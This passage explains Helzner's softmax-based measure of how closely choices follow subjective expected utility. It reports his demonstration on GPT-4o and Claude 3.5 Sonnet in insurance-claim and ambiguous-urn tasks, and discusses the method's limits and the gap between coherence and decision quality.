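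Outcomes can still be evidence when an evaluator doesn't know the reasons for a decision, but Helzner also had a practical difficulty. In one of his tests, language models handled insurance claims, and there was no credible answer key for those decisions.

His standard is subjective expected utility. A decision maker who meets it has a probability for each possible state of the world and a utility for each consequence, and chooses an option with the highest expected utility. Helzner measures how closely choices follow this standard with a single number, $\alpha$. If option $k$ has expected utility $\eta_k$, the decision maker chooses it with probability

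$$P(k) = \frac{e^{\alpha \eta_k}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha \eta_j}}$$

When $\alpha$ is zero, the decision maker chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows, they become almost certain to choose the best option. For example, if two options have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, a decision maker with an $\alpha$ of 10 chooses the better one about 73% of the time, and one with an $\alpha$ of 50 does so more than 99% of the time.

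Helzner tried the method on two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model handled insurance claims and chose between bets on urns whose contents were partly unknown. He varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are, and detected an effect on $\alpha$ in two of the four combinations of model and task. He presents this as a demonstration of the method. The results don't support ranking the two models by how rational they are.

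With realistic amounts of data, the method can estimate $\alpha$ fairly precisely, but not the probabilities and utilities behind the choices. A model that sends few claims for investigation may assign a low probability to fraud or a small penalty to paying a fraudulent claim, and its choices could fit either explanation about equally well.

Coherence is also only part of decision quality. A surgeon who believes an operation has a 1% risk of death, when the patient's file clearly supports 30%, may be perfectly coherent in recommending it. Her belief is mistaken, but a test that allows any set of beliefs can't detect that. Recording her estimates and scoring them against how many of her patients die would reveal the mistake.
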